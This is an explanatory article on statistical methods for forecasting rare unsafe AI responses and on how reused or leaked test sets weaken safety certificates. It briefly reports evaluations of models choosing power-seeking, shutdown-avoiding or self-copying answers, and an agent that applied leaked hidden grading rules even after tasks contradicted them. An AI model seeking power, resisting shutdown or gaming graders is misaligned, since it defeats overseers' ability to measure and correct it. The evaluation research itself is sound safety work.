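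With evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the extreme-value method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates, which give developers false reassurance, made up 34% of the extreme-value forecasts and 72% of the baseline forecasts.

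The forecast errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the truth. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method had no advantage over the baseline when the evaluation set was small. With 100 evaluation prompts and a deployment of 10,000, its average error was 2.15 orders of magnitude, against 2.10 for the baseline. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, its average error was 1.29, against 2.03 for the baseline.

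Counting only a fixed sentence as harmful is a narrow definition, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. Their average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, which amounted to 17 percentage points because the probabilities in this experiment were high.

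The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the method's average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

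The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets, because the researchers had to measure the true result to compare it with the forecast. One day of the chat model's traffic is 1,000 times as large as its test, which is at the edge of that range. A year of traffic is 365,000 times as large, and no experiment has checked a forecast at that ratio.

### Where the line goes wrong

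A later test on newer models was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each prompt was scored by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. For each of eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (270 million to 32 billion parameters), forecasts from 44 prompts underestimated the worst case at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts did worst, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

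An evaluation set of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, but enlarging it does not by itself remove the error. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar test on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times as large as the evaluation set. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Developers therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

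Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Even if the tail is straight, the ten highest scores vary between samples, and with the usual estimate i/(m + 1) this tends to make the forecast too high. The tail may also curve. If scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one in 100,000 of the chat model's prompts belongs to a kind that always produces an unsafe response, so that about ten arrive every day. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of them, and the fitted line would then be the same as if they did not exist. Choosing a different curve would not help, because the test scores would contain no information about these prompts.

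Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error across many simulated evaluation and deployment sets. In a game where a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. However, training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its response. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training. They searched for the password in 8,064 full responses from a larger model and found no leaks.

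### What a proof can add

The extreme-value forecast assumes a shape for the tail and has no stated probability of being right, so it is not a certificate. Without that assumption, the invented scores support a much weaker statement. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of prompts have an elicitation probability above 0.24%, the highest value in the table. A day's traffic could therefore include up to 3,000 such prompts, and the data don't rule out that all of them produce unsafe responses every time.

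For a single prompt, the tree search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* proves a lower limit on p(x) without any assumption about tails. One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 0.8, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, giving a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9%. The tree search proved that p(x) was at least 6 in 10 million.

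This lower limit implies that if users sent the prompt a million times, the chance of at least one harmful response would be at least 45%. The search can also reveal how a failure begins. In another case, it found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which the model gave harmful responses.

A lower limit cannot show safety, however small it is, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses. In the Llama experiment, the true probability could be as high as the 4.9% upper limit, about 80,000 times the lower limit. Proving safety requires a low upper limit. To prove by search that p(x) is below one in a million, developers would have to find harmless responses that together account for more than 99.9999% of the probability, which is infeasible for long responses because they have too many possible wordings.

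### Importance sampling for rare failures

Forecasts require good estimates of small probabilities, and direct sampling takes many samples to produce them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that an evaluator needs about 10 million samples to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

Importance sampling lowers the cost by making failures common and then correcting for having done so. The evaluator draws k responses y₁, …, y_k from an altered model that fails more often, and estimates p(x) as

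(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and P and Q are the probabilities of the response under the original and altered models. An unsafe response that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every unsafe response that the original can.

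Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful responses by shifting a model's internal activations towards them. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Evaluation prompts therefore need to match users' wording as well as their subjects.

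Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be too low most of the time. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of failure, most samples will miss it, and the occasional sample that includes it will give far too high a figure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that reweighting was sometimes far off when failures took several forms. Their method reverses the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's word probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures are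 common. It then measures the failure rate and how fast that rate is changing, and extends a straight line back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled responses, but it too assumes that the trend is linear.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise elicitation probabilities could also improve the extreme-value forecast. They would not reveal a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set.

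Evaluators can apply importance sampling to prompts as well as responses. Kim and colleagues generated variants of school mathematics problems and learned which ones tended to cause errors. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the same fraction, 2/7. Sampling the error-prone variants more often reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Correcting for this oversampling requires knowing how likely each prompt is under D_eval, which is easy for prompts generated from a template but not for real traffic. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

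Stratified sampling requires only the share of traffic in each group of prompts. Evaluators test the risky groups more heavily and weight each group's failure rate by its share. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) mentions recent work that adapts Neyman allocation, the classical rule for dividing a sample among groups according to their size and variability. If questions about weapons make up 1% of the chat model's traffic, testing 1,000 prompts from that group without a failure limits its contribution to the overall failure rate to 0.003%. The other 99% of traffic still needs its own limit, and 1,000 prompts without a failure there would allow a rate of about 0.30%.

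Many evaluators can reach a model only through an interface that does not show word probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event without them, by splitting the event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those a longer one and 10% of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long response is 0.1%. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the probability of excessively long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts came from an artificial distribution that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a common basis for comparing models,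 not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

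## What is left of the guarantee once the held-out set has been used before?

The limits and forecasts so far assume that the test prompts had no influence on the model, but developers rarely test only once. Suppose an early version of the chat model gives 12 unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts. The developers change the training data, and the next version gives nine. They reword the standing instructions and the count rises to ten, so they undo that change and try another. After 100 rounds the count is zero. The developers never trained on a test prompt, but they kept each change because it improved the score on those prompts. Some of the changes will have made the model safer in general, while others will have reduced unsafe responses only on these 1,000 prompts.

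Choosing among finished versions is enough to cause the problem. Suppose 100 versions all have a failure rate of 1% and fail independently. The best of them will average about three unsafe responses in 1,000, although it is no safer than the rest. Gradual adjustment can do more damage because each score also guides what the developers try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that correcting for many tests is easy when the developers list the versions beforehand. The same correction fails when each version depends on earlier results.

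### The development process as a channel

The channel that Xu and Raginsky use for learning can also describe the whole development process. S is then the n test prompts, and W is the released model, including its standing instructions and settings. The prompts affect the model only through scores and the decisions based on them. Nothing the developers do with this feedback can add information about the prompts, so I(S;W) cannot exceed the information in the feedback they received.

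Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to bound the bias that arises when analysts look at the data before choosing which result to report. Xu and Raginsky extended the bound from finite lists of options to any set of models. Let P be the joint distribution of the held-out set S and the model W when feedback from S has shaped W, and let Q be the distribution when W is instead tested on fresh prompts. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) equals the mutual information I(S;W).

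The proof begins with a change of measure, which bounds an average under P by an average under Q. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, any function F of the prompts and the model satisfies

E_P[F] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^F].

Let F be λ(R − score), where R is the failure rate of W and λ is any positive number. The left-hand side is then λ times the average generalization gap.

The last term is small because the score is "sub-Gaussian" when the prompts are fresh. A quantity X is σ-sub-Gaussian if ln E[e^(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Outcomes between 0 and 1 satisfy this with σ = 1/2, the fact behind Hoeffding's inequality, and the average of n independent outcomes satisfies it with σ/√n. Substituting gives

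λ · (average gap) ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ²/2n.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2n · I(S;W))/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives

average gap ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W)/n).

With σ = 1/2, this is the √(I(S;W)/2n) of the basic bound.

A choice among 100 finished versions conveys at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, so the average gap with 1,000 prompts is at most 4.8 percentage points. For the 100 versions with a failure rate of 1%, the actual gap was 0.7 points. If their failure rate were 50%, where scores vary most, the lowest measured rate would be about 4.0 points too low on average. The bound is therefore close to the actual gap in this noisiest case, and Russo and Zou show that for normally distributed results it becomes exact as the number of options grows.

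The bound also shows when selection is harmless. If one version is much safer than the others, it will have the best score on almost any sample of prompts. The choice then barely depends on the particular sample, so the mutual information I is close to zero. Russo and Zou call I "information usage" and stress that only information about the noise in the scores is harmful. Adding randomness to the choice also reduces I. If the developers release one of the ten best versions at random, the limit on the average gap falls from 4.8 to 3.4 points.

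### From the average to the test in hand

The bound limits only an average over possible samples, so a low bound doesn't rule out rare but severe failures. Suppose the developers fit the model completely to the prompts on one sample in 20 and ignore the feedback on the rest. The mutual information is low because most samples contribute nothing to it, but 5% of the releases have worthless scores.

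Xu and Raginsky also give a high-probability version of the bound, but it divides the mutual information by β, the allowed probability of failure. For one bit of feedback, 1,000 prompts and β = 5%, it allows a gap of 18.7 points. A better proof could not remove the problem entirely. Dwork and colleagues point out that if an event has probability δ with fresh data, k bits of mutual information can raise its probability to as much as k/(2 log₂(1/δ)). A single bit could therefore raise a one-in-a-billion chance to about one in 60.

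Counting the possible forms of the feedback gives a much stronger result. Suppose the feedback fits into k bits, so that it can take at most 2^k forms. Each form leads the developers to one model, so they could end up with at most 2^k different models. For any one of these, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is more than ε too low to e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most 2^k times as large. Setting 2^k · e^(−2nε²) equal to β gives the description-length bound:

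R ≤ score + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n).

For one bit of feedback, the margin is 4.3 points instead of 18.7. Dwork and colleagues proved this result for any bad event, without assumptions about how analysts use the feedback. The same argument therefore works for the Clopper–Pearson limit if β is replaced with β/2^k.

A score on 1,000 prompts is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, which takes just under 10 bits to write down. If the developers see 100 such scores and adjust the model after each, they receive about 1,000 bits of feedback. The table gives the 95% limits for a final test on the same 1,000 prompts.

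| Feedback from the 100 earlier tests | Bits | Margin above the score | Limit if the final test has no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prompts are fresh) | 0 | 3.9 points | 0.30% |
| Which of 100 fixed versions did best | 6.6 | 6.2 points | 0.76% |
| Pass or fail, with at most three fails | 17.3 | 8.7 points | 1.5% |
| Pass or fail | 100 | 19.0 points | 7.0% |
| Number of unsafe responses | 1,000 | 59.0 points | 50% |

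The chat model's clean score after 100 rounds of adjustment therefore guarantees only that it fails on at most half of all prompts. A model that fails on half of all prompts has a one in 2^1,000 chance of passing 1,000 fresh ones. With 1,000 bits of feedback, the developers could in principle reach 2^1,000 different models, and on average one of those would pass by luck.

Real developers do not search that many models, so 59 points is a worst case, not an estimate of the gap. But they often see more than a count. If they learn which prompts failed, a single test can convey up to 1,000 bits. If they read the prompts, the feedback is as long as the prompts, and the bound is vacuous.

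The third row of the table corresponds to a method that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate. The developers learn only whether each version passes, and they stop using the prompts once a fixed number of versions have failed. There are only 166,751 possible lists of 100 results with at most three failures, so the list reveals little. The benefit depends on the developers doing most of their work on other data and submitting only versions they expect to pass.

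*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) describes a related bound that uses maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the model could improve anyone's chance of guessing some fact about the data. The bound holds with high probability and adds the leakage directly to the exponent, without dividing by β. Maximal leakage is never more than the description length and can be much less when the developers' decisions are noisy.

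### Recognising the prompts instead of reconstructing them

Mutual information can also be large for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts contains a random 20-digit account number that ends up in the released model's standing instructions. The number carries 66 bits, so the mutual-information bound allows an average gap of 15 points. With a 200-digit number, the bound would allow 48 points, although the leak would still involve only one prompt in a thousand. When data can take a continuous range of values, as images or measurements can, a single data point can carry infinitely many bits. Even the average of normally distributed data has infinite mutual information with the data.

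Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this problem by asking how well someone could recognise the data rather than how much of them they could reconstruct. For a test set, their thought experiment starts with 2n prompts in n pairs. A coin flip picks one prompt from each pair for the test set, and nobody uses the other, called a "ghost" prompt. The developers then run their whole process with the chosen prompts and release a model.

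An observer sees all 2n prompts and the released model, and tries to work out how the coins landed. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount that the model reveals about the coins:

CMI = I(W; coin flips | the 2n prompts).

If the development process did not depend on the test prompts, the observer learns nothing and CMI is zero. If the model contains an account number from one prompt, the observer can tell which member of that pair the developers used, but learns nothing about the other pairs. CMI is then 1 bit, however long the account number is. CMI cannot exceed n bits because there are only n coins.

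For outcomes between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

|average gap| ≤ √(2 · CMI/n),

with CMI in nats. The leaked account number then allows a gap of 3.7 points, whether it has 20 digits or 200. They also proved that the average failure rate is at most twice the average score plus 3 · CMI/n. If the score were always zero, one bit would allow an average failure rate of only 0.21%.

CMI does not always give a better bound. For the same number of nats, its square-root bound is twice as large as the one with ordinary mutual information, and it becomes vacuous once the model reveals more than about 0.72 bits per pair. The 100 scores in the worked example hold 1,000 bits, enough to reveal all 1,000 coin flips, so the CMI bound gives no guarantee, while the description-length bound still gives 59 points. CMI helps most when developers have seen a lot of text that contains little information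 about which prompts they used.

CMI is also hard to measure. Estimating it directly would mean repeating the development process with different coin flips, and 1,000 pairs allow 2^1,000 combinations. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) discusses a variant with fewer cases, which leaves out one of n + 1 data points at a time. With n = 1,000, covering every case would still take 1,001 repetitions, and no laboratory could repeat months of human decisions even ten times.

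The theory has become quite accurate for small neural networks, whose training researchers can repeat. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Hellström (2022) found that CMI bounds based on a network's weights were informative at first but grew without limit as training continued. Bounds based only on the network's losses, meaning its errors on each example, stayed nearly tight throughout. Lu and colleagues describe a series of such refinements, the last of which gives the expected gap exactly in some cases. These results help explain why networks generalize, but they do not give developers a numerical bound for a test set that people have consulted for months.

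### A holdout set that developers can reuse

Developers can instead limit what they learn from the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that does this. Developers can study a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the holdout set. For the chat model, these might be 1,000 prompts that developers can see and 1,000 that they can't.

The developers submit a version of the model, and the algorithm computes its failure rate on the open prompts and on the locked prompts. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the algorithm reports the rate on the open prompts, and the developers learn only that the rate on the locked prompts is close to it. If the difference is larger, the algorithm reports the rate on the locked prompts with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold,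 so that the developers cannot find the exact rate by making small changes. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops reporting rates.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one locked prompt changes the probability of any sequence of answers by at most a small factor. The developers' next model depends on the locked prompts only through these answers, so it cannot depend much on any one prompt. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model chosen this way has nearly the same failure rate on the locked prompts as on the distribution they came from. The budget falls only when a version does much better or worse on one set than on the other, so developers who rarely overfit can ask very many questions.

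Dwork and colleagues simulated the problem that the method prevents. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The labels were independent of the attributes, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. From the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, a simulated analyst picked the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set and classified examples by their combined vote.

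With an ordinary holdout set, this classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. Each correlation was small and due to chance, but the analyst had selected 500 that pointed the same way on the holdout data. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check attributes and then to test the final classifier, so a single round of adaptation was enough to produce a false gain of 13 points. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth, and the analyst still found a good classifier in a second simulation where 20 of the attributes carried information about the label.

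The proven guarantee is much weaker than the simulation suggests. If developers want 100 answers to be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and set Thresholdout's budget to one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million locked prompts. A separate fresh test set for each of the 100 versions would need only about 41,000 prompts in total. At these settings, Thresholdout needs fewer prompts than fresh test sets only when there are more than 3,000 versions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and they used less noise in the simulation than the proof requires. With 1,000 prompts, a certificate that counts bits is the better option.

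### How much reuse has cost in practice

The worst case can actually occur, so it is not just a weakness of the proofs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explain that an analyst who receives exact averages can reconstruct almost a whole dataset from a number of questions proportional to its size. The analyst can then easily construct a model whose score is far from its true failure rate. They also cite competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams submit models and see their scores on a reused test set. When the organisers scored the final entries on previously unused data, the results often revealed significant overfitting.

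Later studies found much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the reused and final test sets in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) introduced new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but the models that had done best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models' gains over older models should have been smaller on the new images than on the old ones. The gains were larger, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

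One possible explanation is that most of the improvements these researchers kept were large enough to appear on almost any test set, so keeping them used little information about this particular one. This is less reassuring for a safety test in which the final versions differ by one or two failures in 1,000, because most of that difference is noise and choosing the best score uses much more information about the test set.

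Developers of language models also test many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest scorer would be about two standard errors above their average by luck alone. Real variants differ in quality, so we can't tell from the number of tests alone how much of the winner's lead was luck.

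### When the test prompts enter the training data

Scores reveal much less about a held-out set than the text of its prompts does. In test-set contamination, test items or close copies enter the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect a benchmark's files from the web, along with blog posts and worked solutions that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune on collections that contain similar questions, or deliberately include test items to raise a score. Filters that search for matching strings of words miss paraphrases and translations.

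In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported direct evidence of contamination in four public base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and these had not appeared in the input.

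By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems, 85.4% of a set of school science questions and 80.1% of a set of mathematics problems. In one case it copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and less than 1% of the other two sets. Contamination varies greatly between models, so a benchmark's age or popularity alone is not enough to infer it.

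This test addresses nearly the same question as CMI. If HumanEval's problems had been drawn in pairs and one of each pair published, an observer could have used ERNIE's output to identify the published problem in about 96% of the pairs, and at that accuracy the CMI bound is vacuous.

To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, so its real ability could lie almost anywhere between. But the method also misses leaked items that a model remembers only in paraphrase.

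A controlled experiment can separate exposure from ability. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on a secret association that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the secrets for half of the tasks and a second copy on the secrets for the rest, so each task had both an exposed and an unexposed result. The copies scored 25% on tasks whose secrets they had not seen, the same as guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages.

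The advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh also changed the structure of the data or code. Developers therefore cannot make a leaked test fresh by having a model rewrite it. The size of the effect does not carry over to other cases, because Singh repeated each secret 32 times in training and the gain differed by a factor of three between settings. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites other controlled experiments, from 2025, in which even limited contamination inflated scores, more so for larger models.

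Grading rules can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI agent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks for agents. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and did not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the agent to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. Its output while solving tasks included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In the earlier study, K3.1 kept applying such a rule even after the researchers changed the task to contradict it.

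Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal the same problem, although the evidence is less direct. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with the new ImageNet images, part of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder.

These studies all measured ability, but public collections of harmful prompts can leak by the same routes. A model that learned to refuse those particular prompts would score below R_eval, and one that learned the judge's rules could satisfy them without being safer. Developers cannot rely on detecting such contamination afterwards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, forms of model access and stages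 of training.

A fresh sample makes detection unnecessary. If the chat model's developers freeze the model, draw 1,000 new prompts from D_eval that nobody has published or trained on, and test once, a result with no failures again certifies an upper limit of 0.30% on the failure rate, whatever they did with the old prompts. If the model fails on any of the new prompts and the developers change it because of those failures, the new prompts become part of the development process too.

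## How do rate-distortion bounds work, and when would an evaluator need one?

The mutual-information bound for a model shaped by data can become useless because of details that barely affect the model's behaviour, such as a 200-digit account number in the chat model's standing instructions. Rate-distortion bounds replace the model, within the proof only, with a coarser version that omits such details, then add an allowance for the difference between the two.

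### Describing data with errors allowed

Claude Shannon worked out how many bits it takes to describe data when the description may contain some errors. Suppose a clerk has to report 1,000 fair coin flips. An exact report takes 1,000 bits. If up to a quarter of the flips may be wrong, the clerk could report 500 of them and let the reader guess the rest, since about half of those guesses, or 250 flips, would be wrong. The best possible code needs about 189 bits.

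The saving comes from coding all the flips together. There are 2^1,000 possible sequences, and each has roughly 2^811 others that differ from it in at most 250 places. A codebook of about 2^189 well-spread sequences can therefore contain a close enough match for nearly every sequence, and the clerk only has to send the number of the matching entry. For a fair coin and a share d of errors, the smallest number of bits per flip is

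rate(d) = 1 − h(d), where h(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d).

The rate is 1 bit when d = 0 and half a bit when d = 11%. It is zero when d = 50%, because guessing achieves that without any report.

Shannon's rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information I(W;Ŵ) between a source W and any approximation Ŵ whose average distortion, under any chosen measure of error, is at most d. The function is most useful for continuous quantities. Reporting a random number between 0 and 1 exactly takes infinitely many bits, but one bit is enough to specify which half it lies in, and the midpoint of that half is at most 0.25 away. Each further bit halves the largest possible error.

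### The bound for trained models

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, applied this idea to learning. Let S be a dataset of n examples, W the model that training produces from it, and Ŵ a stand-in for W. The rate is now the smallest mutual information between the data and any permitted stand-in:

rate(d) = min I(S;Ŵ), subject to |average gap of W − average gap of Ŵ| ≤ d.

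The gap here is the generalization gap. If the loss on each example is σ-sub-Gaussian, the bound is

|average gap of W| ≤ √(2σ² · rate(d)/n) + d,

with the rate in nats.

The proof takes two steps. For any permitted stand-in Ŵ, the absolute value of W's average gap is at most d larger than that of Ŵ's. Xu and Raginsky's mutual-information bound then limits the absolute value of Ŵ's average gap to √(2σ² · I(S;Ŵ)/n). This holds for every permitted stand-in, including the one with the least information about the data. Setting d = 0 and Ŵ = W gives the original bound.

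In the account-number example, the stand-in can be the same chat model with the number blanked out. If the number affects only the response to the one prompt it came from, blanking it changes the score on 1,000 prompts by at most 0.1 percentage points and has almost no effect on the failure rate. If the model contains nothing else from the prompts, the stand-in's information rate is zero and the bound on the average gap is about 0.1 points. The ordinary mutual-information bound was 48 points, and the conditional mutual-information bound was 3.7.

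In a second proof in the paper, the rate determines the size of a codebook. The proof considers m separate datasets, with a model trained on each, and a codebook, fixed in advance, of lists of m stand-ins for those models. If e^(m·rate) lists are enough to match nearly every outcome, the problem reduces to finding the largest average gap among that many fixed lists. This is the same argument as counting the models that a limited amount of feedback could produce. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) also codes many learning problems together, and proves under several assumptions that the minimum number of bits per problem converges to a rate-distortion function as the number of problems coded together grows.

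For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is 1/2 and the first term becomes √(rate(d)/2n). With n = 10,000 and before adding d, the margin is 5.9 percentage points for a stand-in that holds 100 bits (69.3 nats) about the data, 18.6 points for 1,000 bits, and 100 points for about 29,000 bits. At a million bits it is 589 points, so the bound is vacuous. A model that holds a million bits about its data can still have an informative bound, but only if some stand-in with a similar gap holds far fewer.

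### What counts as distortion

Sefidgaran and colleagues measure distortion as the difference between the original's generalization gap and the stand-in's. The stand-in does not need to have similar weights, or even to perform well. A stand-in that fails 30 percentage points more often than the original, both on the sample and on new prompts, has the same gap and therefore zero distortion. This allows a much lower rate than requiring the stand-in to imitate the original closely.

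However, nobody can measure this distortion directly, because each gap includes an unknown failure rate. For example, a stand-in that ignores the data altogether has a rate of zero and an average gap of zero, so its distortion is the average gap of W. The bound then equals the unknown gap it was meant to limit. To get a useful number, an evaluator needs a separate argument that limits the distortion.

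One such argument assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the model's weights by a distance t changes the loss on any example by at most L·t, for some constant L. The failure rate and the score then each change by at most L·t, so the gap changes by at most 2L·t. Distance between weights can therefore replace distance between gaps, and the rate becomes an ordinary rate-distortion function of W, which an evaluator can estimate numerically if the distribution of trained models is known.

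Rounding a model's weights shows the trade-off. In this invented example, 100 weights between 0 and 1 determine the model, and n is 10,000. Moving every weight by t changes the failure probability on any prompt by at most 0.2t. Rounding each weight to b bits moves it by at most half of 2^(−b), so d is at most 20 points divided by 2^b.

| Bits per number | Total bits | Margin from the bits | Allowance d | Limit on the average gap |
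|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,200 | 33.3 points | under 0.1 | 33.3 points |
| 8 | 800 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 300 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 200 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At high precision, dropping bits barely increases the allowance and lowers the bound. Below 3 bits per number, dropping more bits raises the bound because the allowance grows faster than the margin shrinks. The best precision increases with n, because each bit adds less to the margin when there is more data.

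The model in use keeps its full precision. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) describes a training method that likewise uses a distorted copy only to measure complexity and passes the undistorted values to the rest of the network.

### Where lossless bounds fail

Sefidgaran and colleagues apply their bound to the average of normally distributed data, for which the mutual-information bound is infinite. They assume a loss that changes by at most L times the squared distance between two models. For n data points with k independent coordinates of variance v, their bound is 2Lkv/n. With k = 1, v = 1, L = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0002. The stand-in here is a constant that contains no information about the data. A constant works because the average of so many points is very close to its expected value.

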